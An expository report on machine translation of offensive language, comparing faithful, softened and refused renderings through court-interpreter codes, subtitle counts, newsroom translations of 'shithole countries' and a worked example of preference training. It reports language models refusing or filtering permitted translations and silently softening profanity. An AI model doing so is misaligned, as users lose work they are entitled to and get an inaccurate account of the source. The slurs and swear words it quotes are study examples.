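# Machine translation of offensive text: faithful rendering versus sanitizing

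## What a faithful translation owes an offensive source

People use machine translation for news and manuals, and also for quarrels, threats, song lyrics and social media posts, which often contain insults, swearing and slurs. A system can carry the offensive words over, weaken them, leave them out or produce no translation. Developers and researchers disagree about which it should do. Systems also sometimes add offensive words when translating harmless text, and researchers have studied this error more than the softening of offensive text.

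Take the French sentence "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot", addressed to someone who will not stop talking. A system translating it into English could return any of these:

- "Shut up, you idiot." This is faithful: the same insult at about the same strength.
- "Be quiet, silly." This is softened, with milder expressions in place of the offensive ones.
- A message explaining that the system cannot translate abusive language. This is a refusal.
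- "Shut the fuck up, you idiot." This is harsher than the source, since nothing in the French corresponds to the swear word.

Only the first version gives an English reader roughly what a French reader would get. A reader of the softened version would guess that the speaker was teasing, and a reader of the harsh one would guess that the speaker was in a rage. A reader who got the refusal would know only that the source contained something offensive.

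### Toxicity, added and deleted

Researchers use *toxicity* as the umbrella term for profanity and for language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or group, though the definition varies between papers. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, mentions a broad definition that covers any language that communicates negativity. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, presented Meta's translation model NLLB-200 and compiled lists of toxic terms for 200 languages. The lists contain swear words, common insults, pornographic terms, hate speech and words for body parts associated with sex, although the team conceded that some vulgar slang is not toxic.

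Slurs always have a target, whereas profanity (swearing and obscenity) doesn't need one. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, describe slurs as expressions that denigrate people purely for belonging to a group. Their example is "mudblood", the slur in the Harry Potter books for a wizard with non-wizard parents. "Muggle-born" is the neutral term for the same wizards. Replacing the slur with the neutral term removes the insult without changing who the sentence is about, so a translation can get every fact right and still lose the offence.

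Whether a text is hate speech depends on what it does rather than which words it uses. Hate speech can contain no slurs or swearing ("those people should be driven out of town"), and a slur can appear in a sentence that condemns it. Cepollaro's *Linguaggio d'odio* defines hate speech as any contribution that incites or encourages hatred, contempt, violence or discrimination against social groups identified by factors such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The target also matters in moderation. Under the definitions in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment because chess players are not a protected group.

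*Deleted toxicity* is toxicity in the source that is missing from the output or weaker there. Softening is one cause of it and plain omission is another. *Added toxicity* is toxicity in the output that the source does not contain. When the NLLB team translated a Northern Kurdish sentence about an animal's claw, for instance, the English output had "penis" where "claw" belonged. Sorting sources and outputs into toxic and clean gives four combinations:

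| | Toxic output | Clean output |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic source** | Toxicity carried over, accurately or not | Deleted toxicity |
| **Clean source** | Added toxicity | No toxicity to carry over |

Costa-jussà and colleagues point out that toxic words on both sides do not prove that the system translated them correctly. "Shut the fuck up, you idiot" belongs in the top left cell along with the faithful version, even though it adds a swear word. Whether that word counts as added toxicity depends on the definition. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on translation for 1,600 languages, counts toxic items on each side and treats any surplus in the output as added. *Seamless* uses the term only when the input had no toxic content. The count suits the French example better, because the English contains a swear word that the French speaker did not use.

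Refusals are hard to place in the table. A refusal message contains nothing toxic, so anyone counting toxic items would class it as a deletion, even though the system has produced no translation to judge.

### Two kinds of system

Developers train a dedicated translation model, such as NLLB-200, on pairs of sentences, one in each language. Some pairs come from existing collections of translations, and software has matched up many more from the web. During training, the model predicts the translation piece by piece, using the source sentence and the part of the translation already in place. Training adjusts the model to make the translation in the pair more probable. To translate a new sentence, the model predicts each piece in the same way.

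That procedure does not reward politeness. The model learns to treat insults as its training pairs do, whether they match French insults with English ones or tone them down. Costa-jussà and colleagues examined samples of their data and found that many potentially toxic pairs were toxic on one side only, usually because the other side left out the toxic material and sometimes because it had a much milder version.

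A language model's developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing in many languages, which gives it some ability to translate. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written policy. When a user asks for a translation, the model responds as it would to any other request, so the training that shapes its other answers also shapes the translation.

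Models learn to avoid offence during that later training. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained its Claude 4 models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", using a "constitution" of behavioural principles. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists encouraging kindness and discouraging hate among the defaults, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models toward the behaviour the document describes.

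Developers of dedicated translation models have had less reason to do anything similar. NLLB-200 only translates text that a person has already written, so a user can't ask it for a racist joke. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a paper on reducing added toxicity, likewise says that translation systems are constrained by a source text and are less prone to toxic output than systems that generate text without one.

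The assistants' safeguards can block a translation that the model is able to produce. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports a test of two older language models on a standard set of sentences, in which GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty responses (0.55%) and PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12%). All involved topics such as racial stereotyping, sexual content, drugs or explosives. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech.

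### Fidelity and avoidance

The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, a template for American state courts, says interpreters must preserve the style and register (the level of formality, politeness or vulgarity) of speech. They should interpret every statement, "even if it appears non-responsive, obscene, rambling, or incoherent". The code gives these rules because the English record must reflect precisely what the non-English speaker said, and because that speaker must be on an equal footing with people who understand English. A softened translation misleads the judge and jury about the witness, and a defendant who hears a toned-down version of an insult knows less about the proceedings than an English-speaking defendant would.

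Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* repeats the rule almost word for word and applies it to an awkward case. If a defendant loses his temper and shouts obscenities at a witness, an interpreter working alongside the defence team must still interpret all of it for the court, even though this does not help the defence. The U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters* state the rule more briefly for federal courts, requiring an interpretation that preserves the level of language, with no alterations, omissions or additions.

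A faithful translation need not be word for word. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) warns that an obscenity translated literally may be meaningless or laughable in the other language. It tells interpreters to look for the expression that people would use in the same way and that would draw the same response from listeners. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) calls for the "closest natural equivalent". The California standards forbid interpreters to shift the register to make a statement more socially acceptable, because jurors judge a witness's credibility partly by word choice and tone.

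Under the California rules, when a witness lashes out or bursts into tears, the interpreter should convey the emotion at slightly lower intensity, since the jurors can watch the witness for themselves. This lends little support to softened machine translation, because the rule applies to the interpreter's tone of voice, not the choice of words, and someone reading a translated message usually has only the words.

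Costa-jussà and colleagues adopted much the same norm for software. They wrote that a reliable general-purpose system, which they compared to a human translator, should be able to translate any content in any register, including toxic language, without adding toxicity. They also worried about suppressing whatever a word list flags, because encyclopedia articles on sex or anatomy contain many of the same words. They made one exception, for back-translated training data, the artificial pairs that developers make by running web text through a translation model, because so much of that text is pornographic or abusive.

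Researchers have paid more attention to added toxicity than to deleted toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* describes both as critical but concentrates on the added kind, partly because, in its authors' experience, users mind it more. A person whose polite message arrives as abuse has an obvious grievance, even if this is rare (*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) put the rate between 0% and 5%, depending on the language). But user reactions are a poor guide to deleted toxicity, because someone who receives a softened threat and cannot read the original has no way of knowing that it was softened.

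The opposing norm is that an assistant should not produce abusive language. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a chatbot policy that prohibits profanity, slurs and any abusive language in the chatbot's output, as well as derogatory content about individuals or groups, even at a user's request. The chatbot may point out discriminatory elements in what a user writes, but the policy makes no similar allowance for translation. Read literally, it prohibits the chatbot from translating a French sentence as "Shut up, you idiot", regardless of who wrote the original.

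Such rules are cautious because an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to the output, as OpenAI notes, and because a request to translate could be a pretext for getting abuse written. OpenAI's own policy is looser. Its rule against abuse is a default that a user can generally override by asking to be roasted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "transformations" of user-provided text as allowed for sensitive material such as erotica and gore, and translation is a natural example. Hateful content and abuse have separate entries in the list, so it is unclear whether the permission extends to translating a hateful post.

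The two norms can conflict within a single prompt. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, refused to translate some social media posts and similar text that it treated as offensive or hateful. Adding translation guidelines to the prompt significantly increased refusals, to as much as 8% on two of the datasets, probably because every set of guidelines told the model to preserve profanity.

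### Uttering an insult and reporting one

There is a good case that translating an insult does not count as insulting anyone, and if so, the conflict mostly disappears. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes the noun "insult", a form of words, from the verb, something a person does. A court interpreter who says "you idiot" on behalf of a witness produces the form of words without insulting anyone. Philosophers make a related distinction between using a word to express one's own meaning and mentioning it, for example to quote someone.

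Some courts reason along these lines when they decide whose words an interpretation contains. Under the "language conduit" theory, which *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (2014) examines, a court that finds an interpretation reliable can attribute the words to the original speaker. In *State v. Lopez-Ramos* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a conviction and, according to Justia's summary, held that the hearsay rules did not apply to statements the defendant had made through an interpreter. Critics of the theory object that, on a strict reading of the Constitution, defendants also have a right to confront the interpreter. But even its supporters make attribution depend on reliability, so an interpreter who quietly cleaned up a defendant's language would weaken the grounds for attributing the words to the defendant.

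In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models of the time often failed to distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it in order to rebut it. This led to errors in hate speech and misinformation detection, which censored people who were arguing against the harmful content. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. A model that refuses to translate an insult because the output would be insulting may be making a similar mistake.

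That confusion may not explain the whole avoidance norm, however, because reported slurs still hurt. In *Slurs in quarantine*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024) compared Italian slurs and insults in a plain statement, in direct quotation, in indirect speech, and in a mixed form with quotation marks around only the offending phrase. Every kind of report reduced the perceived offensiveness but did not remove it. People found indirect speech more offensive than direct quotation for slurs, but not for ordinary insults. The researchers hypothesize that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur.

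Stojnić and Lepore argue that a slur's sting does not come from its meaning. The sting survives in a sentence like "'mudblood' has 8 letters", where the word is mentioned rather than used, and it can even spread to unrelated words that sound similar. They describe an instructor who caused outrage in class by mentioning a common Mandarin word that resembles an English racial slur, despite first explaining which word it was. They do not favour blanket censorship, and they allow that the sting can serve artistic, teaching or political ends. If they are right, a faithful translation of a slur can hurt even a reader who understands that the software is only passing it on.

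Machine translation output also normally lacks quotation marks or a phrase like "she wrote" to show that it reports someone else's words. The insult therefore appears as a plain statement, the form that the Italian study found most offensive. Someone scrolling past an automatically translated post may not know where the text came from, unlike someone who pasted it in to be translated.

Court interpreters call themselves "the interpreter" when they need to speak for themselves, so that the written record separates their remarks from the testimony. A refusal message is a clumsier way to mark the system's own words, but the reader can still see that it comes from the system and that the translation is missing. A softened translation such as "Be quiet, silly" reads as the French speaker's own remark, and a reader who didn't ask for a milder version can't tell from the text that it was changed.

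## The possible renderings of a swear word or slur

"Shut up, you idiot" is easy to translate between English and French because both languages have a common insult of about that strength. Often the other language has no such close equivalent. The translator must then give up some part of the original, and people who want a faithful translation can disagree about which part.

### What a translation can preserve

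An offensive expression has a literal sense, a strength and usually a target, the person or group it insults. It also has a function, which is what the speaker uses it to do. Moreau (2024), in *The Subtitling Strategies Adopted to Render the Four-Letter Words Fuck, Shit*, lists four functions of swearing: venting emotion, offending someone, marking solidarity and being funny.

The literal sense of a swear word is usually the easiest part to give up in translation. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) point out in *Taboo language across the globe* that speakers hardly ever mean swear words literally. Someone who drops a phone and shouts "shit" isn't talking about excrement. A French speaker might well shout "putain", literally "whore", and a translator could swap one for the other without losing anything important.

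The four can differ sharply, as they did in November 2020, when the Uruguayan striker Edinson Cavani, then at Manchester United, used the word "negrito" to a friend in an Instagram post. The Football Association's *Reasons of the Regulatory Commission* (2020) record that he was charged with misconduct over the post. He received a three-match ban and a £100,000 fine, according to The Independent's *Uruguayan academics criticise FA over Edinson Cavani ban*. Cavani took the post down and apologised, and said he had meant the word affectionately.

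Uruguay's national language academy protested. In the statement that The42 quotes, the academy said that Uruguayan couples, friends, parents and children use "negrito" as an endearment, much as they use "gordito", from the word for "fatso". The person addressed need not be dark-skinned. On that account, the four dimensions are:

- Literal sense: "little black one".
- Strength: very mild.
- Target: one friend, whatever the colour of his skin.
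- Function: affection.

No English word preserves all four aspects of "negrito". "Little black man" keeps the literal sense, but it sounds far harsher, makes the friend's race the subject and reads as condescension or abuse. "Mate" loses the literal sense but keeps the other three fairly well. Leaving "negrito" in Spanish avoids the choice, but an English reader who knows no Spanish will probably take it for a relative of an English slur.

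For most readers, "mate" is the best of these. But a disciplinary panel needs the Spanish word with an explanation, because it has to judge the word the player chose. The academy was describing Uruguayan usage among people who are close. The same word could be hostile from a stranger or in another country, so a translator needs to know who is talking to whom.

### Words without a counterpart

Matching the strength of a swear word is hard because languages differ in what they treat as shocking. Sulpizio and colleagues asked 1,046 people across 17 countries and 13 languages to write down every taboo word they could think of. Other volunteers then rated the words by picking the most and least offensive from sets of six. Sexual expressions and slurs ranked near the top almost everywhere, but sexual expressions dominated in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples, while slurs were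 very prominent in the English-speaking countries and parts of central Europe. Blasphemy was among the 20 most offensive or taboo expressions only in Italy, so an Italian blasphemy translated word for word into English would probably lose much of its force.

Translators can't use these ratings to build a table of equally strong words across languages, because each score ranks a word only against the others on its own language's list. A high score in Thai and a high score in Finnish need not mean the same degree of offence. A word's strength can also be measured in more than one way. Sulpizio and colleagues asked some raters how offensive they personally found a word and others how unacceptable it was in most social situations. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.71, so a word can score differently on each. "Vagina", for instance, is generally not offensive but is taboo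 in some settings.

A language may also have no slur for the group in question. Ávila-Cabrera, in *The treatment of offensive and taboo terms in the subtitling*, gives an example from Quentin Tarantino's film *Reservoir Dogs*, where a character mentions "Toby the Jap". Speakers in Spain don't usually use a derogatory term for Japanese people, so the Spanish subtitler wrote "la chinita Toby", roughly "the little Chinese girl Toby". Ávila-Cabrera classes the offence as maintained, which seems fair as a judgment of its strength. But the subtitle targets Chinese people rather than Japanese people, so anyone searching the subtitles for anti-Japanese remarks would miss it. Ávila-Cabrera also describes Filmer's study of the film *Gran Torino*, whose Italian versions reproduced some of the racial slurs and added homophobic insults.

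### Five actions

Translators of social media posts meet swearing alongside typos, slang and emojis, and they need a policy for all of it. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Lydia Nishimwe, Benoît Sagot and Rachel Bawden compared the instructions that the creators of four datasets gave their human translators. They sorted the possible treatments into five actions:

- *Normalise*: correct the text or make it standard, so that "cryign" becomes "crying" before translation. For a swear word that the writer has disguised, normalising means restoring it: "f*ck" becomes "fuck".
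- *Copy*: leave the item exactly as it is, as with an emoji or a username.
- *Transfer*: use an equivalent in the other language. French readers get "MDR" ("mort de rire", dying of laughter) for "LOL". One translator turned a "casse couille" awakening, literally a ball-breaking one, into "a pain in the ass of a wake-up".
- *Omit*: skip the item and put nothing in its place, as when a translation leaves out a username.
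- *Censor*: substitute something less offensive, so that "fucked up" becomes "made a mistake". The category also covers strong words used figuratively. A joke about having killed oneself after a boring game, for example, becomes a joke about having harmed oneself.

This report calls censoring "softening". Normalising can make a text look ruder because it removes the asterisk that masks a swear word. Nishimwe and colleagues found only normalising, copying and transferring in the instructions to human translators. They added omitting and censoring because machines can be expected to do both, and one of the language models they tested did soften profanity by default.

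The datasets agree about open swearing and disagree about disguised swearing:

| Dataset | Texts | Open profanity ("fuck") | Self-censored profanity ("f*ck") | Rules shared with RoCS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCS-MT | English Reddit comments, into French and four other languages | Transfer | Restore | – |
| FooTweets | English tweets about the 2014 World Cup, into German | Transfer | Restore | 9 of 12 |
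| MMTC | Tweets in 13 languages, into English | Transfer | Restore | 7 of 12 |
| PFSMB | French forum and social media posts, into English | Transfer | Keep the disguise | 5 of 12 |

RoCS-MT tidies the text the most. Its translators worked from a version of each sentence with standard spelling, punctuation and capital letters, but were supposed to keep the swearing. The dataset thus treats non-standard writing as a fault to correct and profanity as part of the message. However, explicit or triggering content was filtered out beforehand, so the translators faced fewer hard cases. PFSMB is at the other extreme and preserves even stretched words, translating "ouiii" as "yesss".

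A translator could reasonably restore the word in "f*ck" if the asterisk is only a way of spelling it, perhaps to get past a filter, or keep the disguise if the writer wanted to soften the word. PFSMB's brief written instructions tell translators to keep the register but don't mention profanity, so Nishimwe and colleagues apparently inferred this rule from the translations. An automatic score that compares a system's output with a single human translation will favour whichever convention that translator followed.

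A translation can lose a swear word even when the rule is to keep it. The FooTweets dataset's rule is to transfer profanity, and its creators took special care to preserve the tweets' informality and sentiment. But for the English tweet "dont fuck with Merica, even in sports", the human translator wrote "leg dich nicht mit Merica an", which is ordinary German for "don't pick a fight with America". This keeps the warning but contains no vulgar word. The translator may have preferred a natural German sentence to a ruder, more awkward one.

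### One obscenity in many newsrooms

In January 2018, newsrooms around the world had to translate the phrase "shithole countries" within hours. According to people briefed on a White House immigration meeting, Donald Trump had used it for Haiti and African nations when asking why the United States accepted people from there. At the time, Trump denied using that language, but Cooper (2025), in *At Pennsylvania rally, Trump boasts about once using this slur*, reports that he later confirmed it.

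The examples below come from journalists' round-ups of the translations in The World (2018), an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times, and Lloyd Parry's *A 'shithole' by any other name* (2018).

| Outlet or country | Rendering |
|---|---|
| *El Mundo*, Spain | "agujeros de mierda" (holes of shit) |
| Radio Programas, Peru | "agujeros de porquería" (holes of filth) |
| France | "pays de merde" (shit countries) |
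| Canada, in French | "trou à rats" (rathole) |
| Kyodo News, Japan | "kusottare" (dripping with excrement) |
| NHK, Japan | filthy countries |
| *Taifa Leo*, Kenya | "nchi za kinyesi" (close to the original, with a gentler word for excrement) |
| *Mwananchi*, Tanzania | "mataifa chafu" (dirty countries) |
| Yonhap, South Korea | beggar's den |
| CNA, Taiwan | countries where birds don't lay eggs |

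Round-ups like these favour colourful cases, so they show the range of choices but not how common each one was. Abdelkader (2018), in *Foreign-language media get creative covering Trump's phrase heard around the world*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of an exact translation in some languages and to differences in how cultures interpret the phrase. These factors can't fully explain the renderings, because outlets working in the same language made different choices. Kyodo used a crude Japanese rendering, but the national broadcaster NHK did not. The Peruvian station chose "porquería" even though Spanish has "mierda". The clearest evidence comes from Kenya, where *Taifa Leo* rejected a more direct Swahili term that its editor, Gilbert Mogire, called "unprintable".

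Some of the freer versions still preserve part of the original. Language Log's *Translating Trump* suggests that the Taiwanese phrase about birds is best understood as "godforsaken countries". That phrase keeps the target and some of the contempt but drops the obscenity. The Croatian site Express.hr used "vukojebina", which refers to a place where wolves fornicate and which people use for somewhere far from civilisation. The word keeps the obscenity, and the Associated Press considered phrases like this arguably cruder than the original, but it shifts the meaning from squalor to remoteness.

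Other outlets avoided choosing an equivalent. Several Dutch media copied the English word into their headlines. Voice of America's Thai service explained what the word meant and what it implied about Trump's view of the countries. An explanation is too long for a headline, but it gives readers both the word's literal meaning and its contempt.

Newspapers also soften swear words within a single language. When Trump told the story again at a rally in October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Trump says US should prioritize migrants from Norway, Sweden over conflict-hit nations* printed the phrase as "shi*house countries". Someone translating that article would have to decide whether to restore the letter, to convey what Trump said, or keep the asterisk, to convey what the newspaper published. The four datasets are divided on the same question.

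### Counting losses in subtitles

Subtitles make it possible to count how often translators soften. Moreau examined the French subtitles for the first season of *Orange Is the New Black*, a Netflix series set in a women's prison, and traced 338 uses of "fuck", "shit" and their variants:

| What happened in the French subtitle | Uses |
|---|---|
| Kept as a swear word with the same grammatical role | 90 |
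| Omitted | 85 |
| Replaced with a standard word or phrase | 78 |
| Replaced with informal or slang wording that is not vulgar | 60 |
| Dropped or weakened, with a vulgar or pejorative expression added elsewhere in the line | 25 |

Only about a third of the uses, 115 of 338, were kept or made up for nearby, even though Netflix instructs its French subtitlers never to censor dialogue and to render expletives as faithfully as possible. Grammar explains much of the gap. When a character shouted "fuck" on its own, the subtitler kept a swear word in 22 of 24 cases. When "fucking" was an adverb, as in "She's fucking dangerous", the subtitler used a swear word in the same role in only 4 of 72 cases. The French "putain de" often sounds wrong or is ungrammatical there, so the subtitle reads "Elle est dangereuse". None of the 86 uses of "shit" to mean "thing" became a swear word in the same role, and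 most became a neutral word such as "ça" ("that"). Little offence was lost, since this use of "shit" is closer to a rude synonym than to an outburst.

The last row of the table shows how comparing texts word by word can mislead. A character complains that a woman has "issued a fucking fatwa against me", and the French subtitle says that she stuck a fatwa "au cul" (on my ass). The subtitle has no equivalent for "fucking", but it is about as vulgar as the original line.

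Ávila-Cabrera found that the Spanish subtitles of *Reservoir Dogs* kept a higher share of offensive terms, though the count included references to drugs, violence and death as well as swearing. Of 645 offensive or taboo terms, the subtitles maintained the force of 325, strengthened 37, toned down 33, replaced 56 with neutral wording and omitted 194.

Subtitlers often blame lost words on lack of space, so Ávila-Cabrera compared each subtitle's length with the number of characters that viewers could read in the time available. Lack of space could justify only 22.4% of the omissions and neutral replacements. The line "You're not gonna fucking die, kid, all right?" became "No te vas a morir, ¿vale?", which uses 25 characters where 63 would have fitted. Ávila-Cabrera suggests that the subtitler may have been censoring the film, perhaps voluntarily. That is possible, but there may have been room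 for a swear word and no natural one to use, as the French adverbs show. The subtitler could not be found for an interview, so the motive remains a guess.

The variety of language that a medium uses can also push translators to soften swear words. *A comparison of euphemistic strategies applied by MBC4 and Netflix* looks at two sets of Arabic subtitles for the sitcom *How I Met Your Mother*. Netflix's version showed little or no censorship and mostly used literal equivalents for the taboo terms. Some of these kept the sexual reference fully explicit but were more formal than the English. Many vulgar Arabic words belong to colloquial speech, whereas mass media usually use standard Arabic.

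### Which renderings are errors

Some renderings are wrong whatever the translation is for. Translating a Uruguayan's friendly "negrito" as a racial insult is wrong because it reverses the speaker's intent, and turning a real threat into banter is also wrong. So is translating an idiom literally when the result makes no sense to readers. For example, translating "vukojebina" as "a place where wolves fornicate", with no explanation, would baffle readers of an English newspaper.

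Replacing a slur with one that targets a different group is nearly always an error in a factual text. If a witness reports hearing an anti-Japanese slur, a translation that uses an anti-Chinese one misstates what happened. The swap is easier to defend in a film, where the slur mainly serves to show the audience that the character is a bigot.

Softening and omission can't be judged this way, because the same choice is right for one job and wrong for another. Netflix's *Supplementals & Marketing Assets Timed Text Style Guide* prohibits censored dialogue except when someone has ordered a "safe" trailer for all audiences. Netflix's *Extraneous Content* classes "s---" in a subtitle as an error for the supplier to correct, unless the soundtrack censors the word too. NHK's "filthy countries" gave viewers the gist of the news, but it would be a poor translation for a historian studying how presidents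 talk, and a court interpreter who softened a phrase like this would be breaking the rules. Content moderators need, among other things, the local meanings of slang.

Machine translation systems often have no information about why someone wants a translation. A person pastes in a post and chooses a language, but that input doesn't show whether the reader is a curious tourist or the person the post threatens. An evaluator who also lacks this information can still record that "filthy countries" is milder than "shithole countries", so the translation has removed some toxicity. But the evaluator can't call that an error without knowing what the reader wanted the translation for.

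## How language models soften offensive text or refuse to translate it

When a user asks a language model to translate an insult without saying what the translation is for, the response depends partly on how the developer trained the model to behave in ordinary conversation. Training against offensive output can make a softened translation more likely than a faithful one, and it can also teach the model to refuse. Researchers have observed both softening and refusal, but the rates vary widely with the model, the language and the prompt.

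### How preference training can change a translation

A model that has only learned to predict text gives each possible translation some probability. Suppose "Ferme-la, espèce d'idiot" has only two possible English translations, the faithful "Shut up, you idiot" (probability 0.7) and the softer "Be quiet, silly" (probability 0.3). The softer one has a fair chance because human translators often tone down insults, and the model has learned from their work.

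The developer then trains the model on preferences, usually in these steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts. Human raters, or another model with a written policy, choose the better answer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives any answer a score, called the reward.
3. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

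If raters tend to reject abusive answers, the reward model learns to give insults low scores. It may also give translated insults low scores, since "Shut up, you idiot" is the same text whether an assistant is insulting a user or translating a French speaker. The model can learn the difference only if the raters saw translations and marked down the ones that lost an insult. A rater who couldn't read the source would probably prefer the politer version.

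There is a standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

In words, multiply each rendering's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescale so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for change, and a small β lets the reward dominate. Suppose that the soft rendering's reward is 1 point higher than the faithful one's and that β is 0.5. Only the difference matters, so the faithful rendering can have a reward of 0:

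| Rendering | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut up, you idiot" | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| "Be quiet, silly" | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |

Training has raised the chance of a softened translation from 30% to 76%. That chance would rise to only 41% with β at 2, which holds the model closer to its old behaviour, and to 96% with β at 0.25.

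The exponential follows from the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If p is the new probability of the soft rendering, the quantity to maximise is:

p − 0.5 × [p ln(p/0.3) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.7)]

The p at the front is the average reward, since only the soft rendering earns a reward, which is 1. The total is highest when p/(1 − p) = (0.3/0.7) × exp(1/0.5), which raises the odds of a soft rendering over a faithful one from 3:7 to about 19:6.

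Users may notice a bigger change than these probabilities suggest, because many systems take the most probable option at every step instead of choosing at random. A system that always returned the likelier of these two renderings would give the faithful one before training and the soft one afterwards. With β at 0.5, a reward difference of just over 0.42 would cause that switch.

A refusal would start out much less likely than a faithful or softened rendering, because human translators almost never write an apology in place of a translation. If its initial probability were 0.001, it would need a reward about 4 points higher than the faithful rendering's to reach a probability of one half. Developers can also teach refusals more directly by training a model on written examples.

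All these numbers are invented, and the formula shows only how softening could arise. None of the experiments below measured the rewards for faithful and softened translations. Real training also changes a single network that handles every kind of prompt, so behavior learned in chat may or may not carry over to translation.

### Gemma, LLaMA and Tower

In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (December 2025), Nishimwe and colleagues had three small language models translate the four sets of social media posts whose translation rules they had compared. The models were Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Tower-7B-v0.2, a version of Meta's older LLaMA 2 trained further for translation. Each translated one line at a time, first with a plain request and then with each dataset's rules in the prompt, including the rule to keep profanity.

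Given the plain request, Gemma tended to choose softer words. These two posts appeared earlier with their human translations, "a pain in the ass of a wake-up" and "leg dich nicht mit Merica an":

| Source | Gemma, plain request | Gemma, with the dataset's rules |
|---|---|---|
| "J'ai mal au crâne j'ai eu un réveil casse couille" | "I have a headache, I had a rough awakening." | "I have a headache I had a shitty wake-up" |
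| "dont fuck with Merica, even in sports" | "Störe Amerika nicht" (don't disturb America) | "Fick nicht mit Merica" |

The rules worked well on the French post, since "shitty" is about as vulgar as the original. Whether they helped with the German is more doubtful. The plain request produced "Störe Amerika nicht", a bad translation that loses the threat along with the swear word. With the rules, Gemma wrote "Fick nicht mit Merica", which copies the English idiom word for word, and a German reader could take it literally, as being about sex. The human translation reads better than either version.

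The instructions to keep profanity also caused Gemma to add some swear words and explicit terms that were not in the source. Nishimwe and colleagues noticed this when reading the outputs, but they did not count these additions or the softened swear words. The experiment therefore shows a tendency in Gemma but not how often it occurs.

Gemma's softening of swear words may be part of a general habit of tidying text and have little to do with offence. In response to the plain request, it also corrected spelling and grammar, standardised capital letters, added missing punctuation and dropped usernames from the start of posts. The French tweets contained 88 usernames per 100 lines, and Gemma's translations contained 11. Preference training could produce this habit too, if raters like neat prose, but they would then be rewarding polish rather than politeness.

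LLaMA-3.1-8B refused at most 3% of the posts in any dataset when given the plain request, but up to 8% when the prompt contained rules. The highest rates were on the French tweets and on a collection of French forum and social media posts. The rate stayed at or below 4% on the football tweets, which were probably tamer, and on the pre-filtered Reddit comments. The profanity rule is a plausible cause of the rise, but each prompt contained twelve rules and the researchers did not test the other eleven without it.

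Unlike LLaMA, Tower did not refuse to translate posts. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) likewise reports that a language model fine-tuned for translation refused less often than Llama 3 in every language tested. The rules had almost no effect on Tower's translations, whichever set was used. On the Reddit comments, its wording tended to be more formal than Gemma's, so a model that translates every post can still lose the tone.

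### What causes refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of training because it reports putting the same question to one model before and after training. The model, s1.1-32B, is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. When asked for "the f word" in Spanish, it went through Spanish swear words at length, then chose "follar" and explained that the word is vulgar.

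Huang and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 1,000 safety examples each. For one copy, every example paired a harmful question with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. When asked again for the Spanish word, this copy produced the same thought and declined to translate the word because many people find it offensive. It also offered to suggest more respectful ways of speaking. Another copy, trained on safety examples with long, varied reasoning, still answered. It listed "joder", "puta" and "mierda", but wrongly concluded that Spanish had no equivalent beginning with "f".

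The training that produced the refusal cut the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut the model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The researchers describe the Spanish question as malicious and count the correct answer as a safety violation, which is hard to accept when any good bilingual dictionary contains the word. They tried only one such question, and it asked for vocabulary, not for a translation of someone's message. They trained the model to imitate written examples, and they caution that training with rewards might have different effects.

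Filters cause some refusals. In the *MultiSlav* test, they caused GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 to each return nothing for fewer than 1% of translations. The test, run in March 2024, used 997 sentences in 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, or about 20,000 translations per model. Google Translate translated all the sensitive sentences, and its average quality score was close to the language models'.

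The sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but not into Czech, which suggests that the safeguards did not depend on the English alone. Chance may also have played a part. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reports in its post *More Experiments With LLM Translation* that PaLM returned nothing on 6 of 11 attempts to translate the same two paragraphs of a Chinese news story. If a model can block a text on one attempt and translate it into the same language on another, one attempt per language isn't enough to establish that the language made the difference.

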